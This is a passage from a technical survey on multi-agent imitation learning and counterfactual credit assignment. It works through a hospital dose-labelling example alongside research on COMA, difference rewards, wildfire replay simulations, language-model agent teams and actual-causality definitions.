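up to logarithmic terms. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It compares how often a situation arises when one player exploits the other's clone with how often it arises in the records, and takes the worst case. A situation that makes up 20% of play after such a departure but only 1% of the records gives a ratio of 20. If it never appears in the records, $C$ is infinite and the bound is useless. More data from the same pair doesn't help, and for every method that uses only fixed records, there is a game of this kind on which it fails. This remains true even if the learner knows exactly how actions change the state of the game.

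In a later paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) showed that the records must also cover foolish departures. Their example has three states. In the starting state, one player chooses between a quiet state and a contest that a competent opponent would win. Experts never enter the contest, so the clone doesn't learn how to play it, and a player who enters "irrationally" can beat the clone. The hospital equivalent would be a mistake so obvious that no experienced preparer makes it, and the checker's clone therefore doesn't learn how to handle it.

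The success of copying depends on what the records contain as well as which situations they cover. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that matching both situations and actions recovers the experts' equilibrium if the experts visit every situation. Matching situations alone is not enough, even for a cooperative pair. In the paper's example, two players share all rewards and move among three states. The copy spends a third of its time in each state, as the experts do, but gets there by different actions. It earns −1 per step, while the experts earn an average of 2/3. A learner that tracked where each syringe went, but not what anyone did to it, could make this kind of mistake.

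Bergerault and colleagues also found a case in which full coverage isn't necessary. If each expert's strategy is dominant, meaning the best one whatever the others do, then the most any player could gain by departing from the clones is at most

$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of players, $\epsilon$ is the cloning error and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 4, on a scale where the worst possible gap is 20.

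If everyone cares only about correct doses, labelling is dominant because it raises the chance of success whichever check follows. In the variation where skipping saves effort, labelling is no longer dominant, because skipping is the better choice when the checker will make up for it. So a norm is easiest to copy safely when following it is best even among colleagues who would make up for a lapse.

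These guarantees assume that the demonstrators play an equilibrium, which seriously limits their use for teams whose members cover for each other. The original hospital pair doesn't meet this assumption if both care only about correct doses, since the preparer could raise success from 92.5% to 95% by labelling everything. Whenever someone regularly covers for an avoidable lapse, the team is probably not at an equilibrium, unless the person who lapses gets something out of it. The warnings apply to such teams better than the guarantees do, because they rest on missing information that worse demonstrators don't supply.

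When the data also carry information about rewards, the usual requirement is "unilateral coverage", which means, according to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), that the data cover an equilibrium and every departure from it by one member alone. Suppose good practice is to label every dose and do a full re-check only when a label is missing. The hospital records cover the preparer's departure, a skipped label followed by a re-check, but not the checker's, a re-check of a labelled dose. Even data with unilateral coverage might leave out the combination that ruins the preparer's clone, a skipped label and a quick check, because it requires both people to depart from good practice.

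Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, show that cloning needs less coverage if the learner describes situations by features that unseen cases share with seen ones. For example, a checker's clone might treat a missing label like a smudged one. They also warn that a description can be too coarse. If every situation looks identical, coverage is perfect but the learner can't tell when to do what, like the checker that can't see labels.

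### Asking the expert, or practising without one

The learner could also ask an expert about the missing situations. BLADES, a method from Tang and colleagues, runs the copy with each possible departure by each member, asks the expert what to do in the resulting situations, and retrains on the answers. Freihaut and colleagues point out that its computation grows exponentially with the number of situations. Their own method, MURMAIL, looks for situations where the copy differs most from the expert and asks about those. Halving the error in its theoretical guarantee requires 256 times as many answers, while a later method, MAIL-WARM, needs only four times as many. A version that Viano and colleagues built for neural networks clearly outperformed cloning in experiments on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

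These methods assume that an expert can answer at any point and that their answers match what they would actually do. A checker might well tell a researcher that she would re-check every unlabelled dose, but then fail to do it at the end of a night shift.

Practice among copies takes fewer resources. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used 101,096 two-player games of Hanabi to train clones of human players. Because clones alone cope badly with unfamiliar positions, the researchers then had copies play each other, rewarding good scores and penalising departures from the human clone. These players did better than the clones and still played much like people. But each practised with a copy of itself, so it encountered new positions without having to adapt to a partner who played differently.

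### One demonstrator, one seat at a time

*R2BC* (Round-Robin Behavior Cloning) changes how the demonstrations are made. A person controls one robot for an episode while the others run the policies they have learned so far, then moves on to the next robot. At regular intervals, every robot retrains on the demonstrations the person gave while controlling it, so later demonstrations are made with better teammates.

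In the four simulated tasks, where a program played the demonstrator, *R2BC* matched or beat cloning from recordings in which an expert program controlled all the robots at once. This is surprising because the teamwork in those recordings was nearly perfect. The likely reason is that the recordings contained few examples of recovering from errors, while half-trained teammates make many errors and the demonstrator has to show how to deal with them. Results became unreliable when the researchers replaced the learning teammates with robots that stood still or moved at random, although randomly moving teammates sometimes worked as well on one task.

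*R2BC* also tested its method on three small physical robots, using 240 demonstrations per method for each task, which the researchers gave themselves in simulation. The method scored 5.9 times as high as joint cloning at pushing a block (p = 0.013) and 3.25 times as high at navigation, though the latter result was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Each figure comes from five starting positions. For joint cloning, one person had to steer all three robots at once with two gamepads, so the comparison is with an overloaded demonstrator and doesn't show how *R2BC* would compare with a recording of three skilled people.

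A clone made this way still can't be expected to surpass its demonstrator. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the *R2BC* clones to guide the robots while they learn by trial and error from the team's reward. At each step, every robot has two possible actions, one from its clone and one from its new policy. With three robots that makes eight combinations, and networks trained to predict future reward choose among them. Training also moves the new policies towards the clones' actions, but only where those networks predict more reward from the clones' actions. After training, each robot uses only its new policy.

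| Task (higher is better) | *R2BC* clones | Demonstrator | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −48.7 | −17.9 | −20.9 |
| Buzzwire: guide a ball through a corridor | −137.5 | −71.2 | −68.9 |
| Balance: share of successful lifts | 0.287 | 0.372 | 0.423 |
| Transport: push a package to a goal | 15.7 | 37.2 | 21.3 |

The new method outperformed the clones in every task and the demonstrator in two. Three other methods learned almost nothing on Balance and Transport, but one that replayed stored demonstrations finished slightly ahead on Navigation. In another test, on Buzzwire, one of the researchers gave 24 demonstrations with a gamepad, and only 13 reached the goal. Even so, the new method scored −87.7, compared with −143.4 for the clones.

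This method does assign credit, because some of the combinations differ in only one robot's action, and comparing their predicted rewards estimates what that action contributes. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the choice to "all clones" or "all new policies", results barely changed on three tasks, but the score on Transport fell from 21.3 to 15.3. On that task, the clones were often right for some robots and wrong for others at the same moment. They suggest that demonstrations from one seat at a time provide information about each robot's contribution that joint demonstrations would not. Their experiments don't test that, and separate clones of each member of a team recorded together could presumably propose actions for the same comparison.

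The method also needs a known team reward and a lot of practice. On Buzzwire, the robots took about 104,000 steps to outperform the clones. That much practice is feasible in a simulator but would be unacceptable with patients.

Neither method records a real team. If an experienced nurse demonstrated both hospital roles beside a half-trained machine, the data would probably include unlabelled doses and sensible responses to them. But they would show one nurse's idea of good practice in both roles, not how two people divide the work or which lapses they tolerate in each other. The lapses in the data would be the machine's, which may look nothing like a busy colleague's. *R2BC* also keeps the early demonstrations, when the person was making up for teammates who could hardly do anything. A clone that couldn't see its teammates' mistakes might keep correcting for them after the mistakes had stopped.

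## Measuring a choice by removing or replacing it

Behaviour cloning ignores the score. The most direct way to use the score is to replace one person's choice with a different one, keep the rest of the record the same, and work out how much the score would have changed. Researchers developed this idea for reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error from rewards. The standard versions hold the teammates' actions fixed, even where real colleagues would have reacted to the change.

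### A default action

For member $i$ of a team, the difference reward is

$$D_i = G(\mathbf{a}) - G(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $G$ is the team's score, $\mathbf{a}$ lists everyone's actions, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ lists everyone's except $i$'s, and $c_i$ is a default action that replaces $i$'s. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described an early form of this measure in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). They called it "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed.

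In the hospital example, $G$ is the chance of a correct dose. Suppose the checker's default is a quick check and the preparer's default is to skip the label:

| What happened | Checker's credit | Preparer's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Label, quick check | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| No label, full re-check | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

Labels and re-checks both get a lot of credit, although in the raw records re-checks looked harmful and labels nearly worthless. Labelling gets 0.45 instead of the 0.05 in the records because the calculation removes the label but keeps the quick check, whereas this checker would have done a full re-check without a label.

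Other defaults give very different numbers. If the checker's default is a full re-check, re-checking an unlabelled dose earns no credit, and the quick check of a labelled dose earns −0.02. If the preparer's default is to label, labelling earns no credit and skipping the label earns 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07. When the default already includes the good behaviour, people are blamed for skipping it but get no credit for doing it.

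Difference rewards also undervalue people who back each other up. Suppose the preparer labels a dose and the checker still does a full re-check. With the defaults in the table, the reward is 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07 for the label and 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 for the re-check, but the two choices together raised the chance of a correct dose by 0.47. The same problem arises with Suzy and Billy's bottle, and Shapley values are one attempt to address it.

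### A person's own habits as the baseline

Someone has to choose the default, and it is often unclear what it should be. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA that avoids the choice. COMA compares an action with the average of everything the agent might have done in its place, weighted by how likely the agent was to do it:

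$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a')\big)$$

$Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the expected total score if the agents take actions $\mathbf{a}$ in situation $s$ and then follow their usual policies. $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done so far. The result $A_i$ is the agent's advantage. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to estimate $Q$ with access to every agent's action. In battles from the video game *StarCraft*, COMA did better on average than the other critic-based methods that Foerster and colleagues tried.

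In the hospital, $Q$ is again the chance of a correct dose. The preparer labels half the time, so labelling a dose that gets a quick check earns

$$0.95 - (0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.50) = 0.225$$

Skipping the label on a dose that gets a full re-check earns 0.90 − (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.97) = −0.035.

The checker always re-checks unlabelled doses, so her average in that situation is 0.90, the same as the re-check achieves. Her advantage is zero however many patients the re-checks save, because the formula compares her with herself.

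A less reliable checker would get more credit for the same act. If she re-checks unlabelled doses with probability $p$, each re-check earns $0.40(1-p)$ and each quick check earns $-0.40p$:

| How often she re-checks unlabelled doses | Credit for a re-check | Credit for a quick check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | never happens |

As she becomes more dependable, she gets less credit for each act of help and a larger penalty for each omission. Her average credit over the actions she takes is always zero, because the expected credit for helping, $p \times 0.40(1-p)$, cancels the expected penalty for not helping, $(1-p) \times 0.40p$. The same is true of any policy in any task. COMA can therefore rank one person's possible actions, but it can't show that one checker is better than another.

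### Learning from credit and copying by it

None of this is a fault in COMA when agents learn by trial and error, because such agents need to know which actions would improve on their current habits. A checker who always re-checks unlabelled doses has nothing to improve in that situation. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged.

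Difference rewards have a similar property. With the teammates' actions fixed, whatever raises $D_i$ also raises the team's score, whichever default the designer picks. But the default affects how easily agents learn. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert had 100 agents each decide whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, so that the included devices' errors would roughly cancel. Agents rewarded with the team's score had difficulty learning. Agents learned best when each one's baseline was an average over its own actions, as in COMA, although a fixed default is easier to compute.

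An imitator instead uses credit to decide which recorded choices to copy, so it has to compare choices made by different people in different situations, where the baselines no longer cancel. If a learner keeps only the hospital choices with positive COMA credit, it discards every re-check. If it uses the difference rewards in the first table, it keeps the re-checks but discards the quick checks, which are the right choice when a dose is labelled. Keeping every choice whose credit isn't negative doesn't work either, because a default action always earns zero, so the skipped labels would stay in.

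For imitation, the most sensible default is probably the minimum a person could do while still showing up for the job, which here is a quick check and no label. Help then earns credit no matter how reliably the person gives it. But the designer has to know the job well enough to define that minimum, and has to interpret a zero as meaning that the choice was no better than the minimum, not that it shouldn't be copied.

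Even a well-chosen default doesn't separate norm-carrying choices from compensating ones. One might try comparing a choice's credit when the teammate lapses with its credit when the teammate doesn't. A full re-check adds 0.40 to an unlabelled dose and only 0.02 to a labelled one, so it looks like compensation. But a label adds 0.45 to a dose that gets a quick check and only 0.07 to one that gets a full re-check. Both drops are 0.38, and they have to be equal:

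$$G(S,R) + G(L,Q) - G(S,Q) - G(L,R) = 0.90 + 0.95 - 0.50 - 0.97 = 0.38$$

Judging by outcomes alone, we could just as well say that the preparer's labels make up for the checker's quick checks. The forces of two people pressing on a plate had the same symmetry. To tell who is making up for whom, a learner must already know that skipping a label is a lapse and doing a quick check isn't.

### Splitting the score into parts

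Value decomposition trains a separate value for each member, $q_i(o_i, a_i)$, based on what that member observes and does, without an explicit baseline. It fits these values so that together they reproduce the value of the team's joint action. The simplest methods add them up. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2026), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted sum, $Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i \alpha_i q_i$. Each agent can then choose its action using only its own value, which is much easier than comparing every combination of everyone's actions. But Bui and colleagues warn that one agent's action can change the situations its teammates meet later, so an agent that maximises only its own value may work against the team.

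Adding up individual contributions works badly on the hospital records. One step in the method of Deshmukh and colleagues fits such a sum by ridge regression, which favors small coefficients when several sets fit. The records contain only two combinations of choices, so the contributions need only satisfy $\varphi_L + \varphi_Q = 0.95$ and $\varphi_S + \varphi_R = 0.90$. With a very light penalty, the regression splits each total evenly, so the label and the quick check get 0.475 each, and the skipped label and the re-check get 0.45 each. A re-check then looks 0.025 *worse* than a quick check. Nothing in the records supports the even split, which comes entirely from the penalty on large coefficients.

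If all four combinations were equally common, the same regression would give a re-check a value 0.21 higher than a quick check, which is the average of 0.40 and 0.02. The sign is right, but the estimate omits the condition "when the label is missing". Deshmukh and colleagues also added terms for pairs of actions, which can represent such a condition, but a learner can estimate these terms only for pairs that occur in the data.

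### Choices that nobody made

Each of these calculations depends on what would have happened after a choice that nobody made. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) gives a short proof that records of the actions people took can't supply this alone. Suppose a critic fits the hospital records, and let $x$ be its estimate for an unlabelled dose that gets a quick check. No recorded dose was both unlabelled and quickly checked, so the critic fits the records equally well for any value of $x$.

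The checker's difference reward for re-checking is $0.90 - x$. If the critic estimates $x$ at 0.50, her reward is 0.40. If it estimates $x$ at 0.95, perhaps because every quick check in the records occurred where the success rate was 95%, her reward is −0.05. The preparer's COMA advantage for labelling is $0.475 - 0.5x$, which is 0.225 in the first case and zero in the second.

In general, changing the critic's estimate for an untaken action by $\lambda$ doesn't affect the critic's error on the records, but it shifts the COMA credit for the action taken by $-p\lambda$, where $p$ is the probability of the untaken action under the agent's policy. The checker's COMA credit is zero for every $x$ only because she never does a quick check on an unlabelled dose, so $p = 0$.

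Real checkers sometimes slip, which provides a little data. A checker who did only a quick check on 1% of 500 unlabelled doses would leave about five examples. If half of such doses come out right, an estimate of that rate from five examples has a standard error of about 0.22. The estimate might also be biased, because her slips might cluster on busy nights, when the preparer makes more mistakes too.

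Large teams leave far more combinations of actions untried. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion possible combinations at every step. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) compared COMA with agents that received exact difference rewards, calculated from a known formula for the team's reward. In a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, COMA learned well with three agents but struggled with larger teams, while exact difference rewards kept working. In a chase game with five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned separately from the shared reward. Castellini and colleagues point out that COMA needs accurate estimates even for actions the agents rarely take.

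Moghaddasi's proof assumes a critic that can give any value to an action it has never seen. Real neural networks generalize to similar cases, so they might estimate the values of unseen actions well. Testing this requires an environment where one can go back and try the other action.

### Replaying a wildfire

Moghaddasi built such a world, a simulated wildfire called FLARE. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 actions, each combining a movement with a suppression method or none. The simulator can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator, and rerun the fire from there with one action changed. A gust that spreads the fire in the first run therefore also spreads it in the second, unless the changed action prevents it.

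In a test on 32 saved moments, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger when the second run drew new random events than when it reused those from the first. With new random events, 47% of the measurements were negative, although true credit is never negative in this simulator because suppression can't increase burning.

Moghaddasi trained agents with four kinds of feedback. For replayed credit, the simulator repeated a single step without one agent's suppression and counted the extra burning. The local reward paid agents for treating cells on or next to the fire, useful or not. Each method had eight training runs, and each trained team then fought the same 30 new fires. The burn score measures how long cells burned, averaged over the map, so lower is better:

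| Feedback during training | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | 24.7% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
| Replayed credit | 20.9% |

Replayed credit beat each alternative in all eight pairs of runs that started from the same random seed. It still did best when Moghaddasi changed the rules so that ground crews had to refill with water and firelines could start from burned ground. Under those rules, teams trained on replayed credit had a burn score of 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for teams trained on the local reward and 21.2% for those trained on the shared reward.

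Four of the eight teams trained with the critic's credit got stuck because a cap on their action scores stopped them learning. Even without the cap, the critic's credit did worse than the shared reward in all eight pairs, so the cap doesn't fully explain the poor result.

Moghaddasi then examined the critics from the four teams that hadn't got stuck. From saved moments in the simulator, Moghaddasi tried each of an agent's 20 actions and ran the fire to its end, with teammates free to respond after the first step. The critics predicted the team's total reward well, with an $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.95. But for individual actions, they were less accurate than giving every action zero credit. The credit they gave was 9 to 16 times too large when measured against 16 replays per action, and 20 to 42 times too large against 64 replays at earlier moments in the fires. More replays raise the ratio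 because they reduce the noise that inflates the measured credit.

A critic can predict the total well and still misjudge the credit for a single move, because a fire's course depends far more on chance and on where it starts than on one crew's next move. Judging from the published figures, the critics' typical error in predicting the total was roughly 80 to 160 times the credit they were supposed to detect. Similarly, an analyst who predicts a hospital's error rate very accurately may still not know how much one re-check helps.

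The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though they received each agent's type as an input. The median rank correlation between agents was 0.98 to 0.99. Rankings from untrained critics of the same design were just as similar across agents, so training had not taught the trained critics to tell the roles apart. In 19 to 47 of the 64 test cases, depending on the critic, none of the 20 actions changed the outcome in any of the 16 replays, but the critic still assigned credit to some of those actions.

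It is unknown whether the critics ranked each agent's actions correctly. The differences between actions were so small that even 256 replays per action, which Moghaddasi ran for one critic, did not reach the precision he had set in advance. The ranking matters because the training method rescales credit within each batch, so credit that was 40 times too large but otherwise correct would have taught the agents just as well. The inflated credit shows that predicting the team's result is a poor test of a critic, but it doesn't explain why the agents learned badly.

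The replayed credit used in training also misses some contributions. If two crews treat the same cell in the same way, neither gets credit, because either treatment would have been enough. The replay covers only one step, so a fireline gets no credit for stopping the fire ten steps later. Labels have the same problem, since their benefit comes when somebody reads them. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps but hasn't tested this. FLARE is also a single simulator whose agents are all software, so its results show how hard credit is to learn, not how much people contribute to their teams.

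### Replaying a conversation

Teams of language models are much easier to replay than fires. If everything an agent reads is in a written log, restoring the log restores the situation. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3, which returns to the point where one agent was about to write a message, has that agent write several alternatives, and lets the later agents finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives.

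With two agents solving mathematics problems, C3 ranked alternative messages using four runs of each. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new runs, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A critic trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.29. When Chen and colleagues used C3's credit for training, the pair solved 82.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 74.5% when both agents received the same overall score and 69.3% with a critic.

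C3 takes its alternatives from the agent's own policy, so, like COMA, it gives about zero credit for each message from an agent whose messages are always equally good. In a chain of ten agents, the first agent's possible messages differed so little in their effect that their rankings in two halves of the data were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.64 in the chain of two).

Removing an agent altogether gives a different measure. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes a pair in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result the Solver gets alone. This raised accuracy on the main test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tried, compared with a shared reward under the same training method. Results on other tests were mixed, and one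 model dropped from 57.5% to 45% on a competition set. The Solver can't get credit in the same way, because without it there is no answer.

Chen and colleagues object that deleting a message also changes what the other agents read, which puts them in a situation they would never normally face. The resulting credit measures the value of having the agent there at all. The distortion is the same for all of that agent's messages, so the credit still ranks them correctly, but comparisons between agents can be wrong.

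Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects in *Wrong but Useful*. Five language-model agents each proposed an answer to a problem, and a sixth read all five messages and gave the final answer. The researchers then removed one message at a time and ran the sixth agent again. For one of the two model families tested, they selected messages that gave wrong answers but had seemed to help. In new runs, these messages raised the sixth agent's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points compared with leaving them out, and by 20 points compared with neutral text of the same length in the same place, so most of the benefit came from the messages' content.

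In one engineering problem, five agents all proposed wrong answers, but a sixth agent that read all five messages still found the right answer in 13 of 40 attempts. When Yang and colleagues removed one message, which contained a correct formula but a wrong final figure, the sixth agent failed in all 20 attempts. When they removed a different message instead, it succeeded in 19 of 20.

Such messages may not be common. Of 73 messages that had looked helpful, 34 passed a second test with new runs, but Yang and colleagues estimated that up to 21 could have passed by chance. The result no longer met their strictest standard when they left out one of the five sets of problems. They also found that replays need to be repeated, because identical inputs led to different outcomes in 2% of paired runs for one model family and 7% for the other.

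Counterfactual credit measures whether a choice helped the team, and a choice can help even if it falls short of the standard the learner is supposed to acquire. A message that gives a wrong answer deserves credit if the team did better with it, but an imitator that copied whatever earned credit would learn to give wrong answers.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* catalogued 84 works up to May 2026, and C3 was the only method among them that explicitly estimated what would have happened with a different message.

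### Why a human team can't be replayed

Chen and colleagues guarantee exact replay only if the log contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the missing parts are random and the researcher can redraw them. A hospital record leaves out how tired the checker was, what she remembered about this preparer, and whether the preparer hesitated while handing over the syringe. Even a perfect record wouldn't help, because nobody can restore the checker's earlier state of mind. She would remember the syringe if she saw it again, and a different checker would have different habits.

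Holding the teammates' actions fixed makes the task easier, though. An analyst calculating the checker's difference reward needs to know how often an unlabelled dose comes out right after a quick check. That depends on the preparer's errors and how many of them a quick check catches, so the analyst doesn't need to know how colleagues would have responded. A hospital could measure this in a training ward with dummy syringes by telling checkers to do a quick check on some unlabelled doses and a full re-check on others.

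Without shared random events, such an experiment needs many more doses to detect a small effect than a large one. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it would need about 20 doses in each group to detect the gain of 0.40 from re-checking an unlabelled dose, and about 1,500 in each group to detect the gain of 0.02 from re-checking a labelled one. People may also check more carefully when they know someone is studying them, and a quick check done on instruction may differ from one done because the checker saw no reason to check further.

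## When teammates would have reacted

A difference reward holds teammates' actions fixed when it removes an act, but colleagues who cover for each other would have reacted to its absence. In a team that covers well, the natural fix of letting them react gives almost no credit even to the acts that contributed most to the result, because the result would usually have been the same without them.

Of 1,000 labelled doses, about 950 are correct after this checker's quick checks. If the preparer had skipped every label, the checker would have re-checked every dose, and about 900 would have been correct, so labelling seems to have added about 50 correct doses. If the checker had kept to quick checks even without labels, only about 500 would have been correct, and labelling would have added about 450. Both figures are right, but they matter for different purposes.

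### Causes with a backup

Lawyers call the question "would this have happened without the act?" the but-for test. It fails in cases of pre-emption, where an act brings about a result and so prevents a backup from bringing about the same result. Suzy's and Billy's rocks are one example, and the label and the re-check are another, but the second is harder to spot in a record. A film would show Billy's rock, because he throws whether or not Suzy does. The checker re-checks only when a label is missing, so the record of a labelled dose doesn't show the backup.

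Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study such cases in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using tasks where several agents act in sequence. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes the second only if the water isn't poisoned yet. He poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. If he hadn't, he would have poisoned it at the second, so saving the victim means changing both choices. The formal but-for test therefore strangely identifies the cause of death as the pair "poisoned the water the first time and left it alone the second time".

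Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a series of definitions of "actual cause" to handle such cases. In the version Halpern published in 2015, applied to agents' actions, a set of actions caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The actions and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if those actions had been different and some chosen set of other actions had stayed exactly as they were.
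3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The second condition deals with the backup. The assassin actually left the water alone at his second choice. If we hold that fixed, the victim lives without the first poisoning, so the first poisoning is the cause. The same reasoning applies to a dose that would have gone wrong with no label and only a quick check. If we hold fixed the quick check that the checker actually did, removing the label makes the dose go wrong, so the label was a cause of the success.

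Holding an action fixed can mislead when someone took it because of what another person did. In a second example from the 2022 paper, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The antidote goes into the water, the poison goes into the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, moving the antidote there would have saved the victim, so under Halpern's definition the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death. But the assassin would have switched drinks, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

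Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of cause that takes account of what each agent knew. It starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have altered the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the altered world. Otherwise, it is only a "contingency", a background condition. The bodyguard's choice is not in the set, because changing the assassin's choice is enough to save the victim. The label remains a cause, but the quick check becomes a contingency, because the checker would have seen that the label was missing.

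To apply this to people, an analyst would have to know what each person had noticed, which an ordinary record doesn't include.

### When a rescue outscores a norm

A preparer whose label is backed up by a re-check has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, the same as Suzy. The 2022 paper extends Chockler and Halpern's measure to people who take several actions. A person's degree of responsibility is the largest value of $m/k$ over all the causes the person takes part in, where $m$ is the number of the person's own actions in the cause and $k$ is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency.

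Now suppose that an unlabelled dose would have gone wrong after a quick check, but the checker's full re-check put it right. Changing the re-check alone would have spoiled the dose, so no contingency is needed and the checker's degree of responsibility is 1. The re-check scores twice as much as the label, though a label would have made it unnecessary. The preparer scores lower only because the checker could cover for him, while nobody could cover for the checker. A learner that preferred choices with a high degree of responsibility would therefore favour compensating choices, such as the re-check, over norm-carrying ones, such as the label, in exactly the teams whose members cover for each other best.

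A person's own backup plan has the same effect. The assassin who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, but one who would have given up after the first chance has a degree of 1, so being more determined makes him less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency toward $k$. This doesn't raise the preparer's degree, because the preparer's backup is another person.

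They also used the card game Goofspiel to test how much the choice of definition matters. Each player starts with cards numbered from 1 to $N$. In every round, a prize card turns up and everyone plays one card. In their version, two teams of two compete, and the team whose cards have the higher total wins the prize card's number in points. Two programs with fixed rules played against opponents who chose partly at random. For each $N$ from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the two programs failed to win and searched for the plays that had caused the failure.

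Even a simple game's outcome can have many explanations. In one five-round game, all four players matched every prize and drew 0–0. Under the new definition, there were 19 combinations of causes, alternative plays and contingencies for that draw.

In at least half of the six-round games, Halpern's definition wrongly counted two or more of the two programs' 12 plays as causes rather than contingencies, and the but-for test wrongly counted three or more. Correcting these definitions changed the programs' degrees of responsibility by a maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers converted causes into degrees. Each figure adds the two programs' changes in the most affected game, so a typical change could be much smaller. One of the corrections, which removed causes with unnecessary parts, changed the degrees under Chockler and Halpern's rule in only one of the 250 games.

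The researchers knew every program's rule and every random event, which nobody knows for a human team. The experiment shows that reasonable definitions of cause can give very different answers, but not which definition gives a learner the best choices to copy.

### Splitting the total effect

Definitions of cause leave out the size of an effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the total counterfactual effect, which is the change in outcome from altering one action when everyone afterwards reacts as they naturally would. The altered action can affect the outcome through what people do next, or through the state of the world, such as a patient's condition. They prove that

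$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through reactions} - \text{reverse effect through the state}$$

To find the effect through reactions, we keep the original action but have everyone respond as if it had been the alternative. To find the reverse effect through the state, we keep those responses and measure what would change if the state went back to how it was under the original action.

The paper defines these quantities for a single recorded episode, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with average success rates. Let $G$ again be the chance of a correct dose, and change a label (L) to a skipped label (S). The checker's reaction is to switch from a quick check (Q) to a re-check (R):

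$$\underbrace{G(S,R)-G(L,Q)}_{-0.05} = \underbrace{\big[G(L,R)-G(L,Q)\big]}_{+0.02} - \underbrace{\big[G(L,R)-G(S,R)\big]}_{0.07}$$

The right-hand side adds $G(L,R)$ and then subtracts it again, and the general proof works the same way. One can also start from an unlabelled dose and ask what adding the label would have changed:

| Effect on the chance of a correct dose | Remove a label | Add a label |
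|---|---|---|
| Total effect | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Through the checker's reaction | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Reverse effect through the state (subtracted) | 0.07 | −0.45 |
| With the checker's action held fixed | −0.45 | +0.07 |

The total effect of −0.05 measures how much worse the outcome is when the preparer skips labels while working with this particular checker. It is the right number to use for a machine that will take over the preparer's job and work with the same checker, but we can learn very little from it about labelling as a norm.

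The +0.02 is the gain from a full re-check when the label is already there, and it's small because there is little to make up for. The 0.07 is the damage that remains when the checker reacts, so labels are still useful even when the checker covers very well.

With the checker held at a quick check, skipping the label costs 0.45. That is the number for a machine whose future colleagues won't notice a missing label. If they would re-check an unlabelled dose with probability $q$, skipping the label changes the chance of success by

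$$-0.45 + 0.40q$$

A designer who knew only that half of the hospital's checkers re-check unlabelled doses would estimate the loss at 0.25, five times the estimate from the original records.

The checker's contribution appears only in the right-hand column. When the dose is unlabelled, having her react as if the label were there lowers the chance of success by 0.40, which is how much her re-check contributed. When the dose is labelled, the same method gives 0.02. A learner looking for rescues therefore has to start with episodes where something had already gone wrong.

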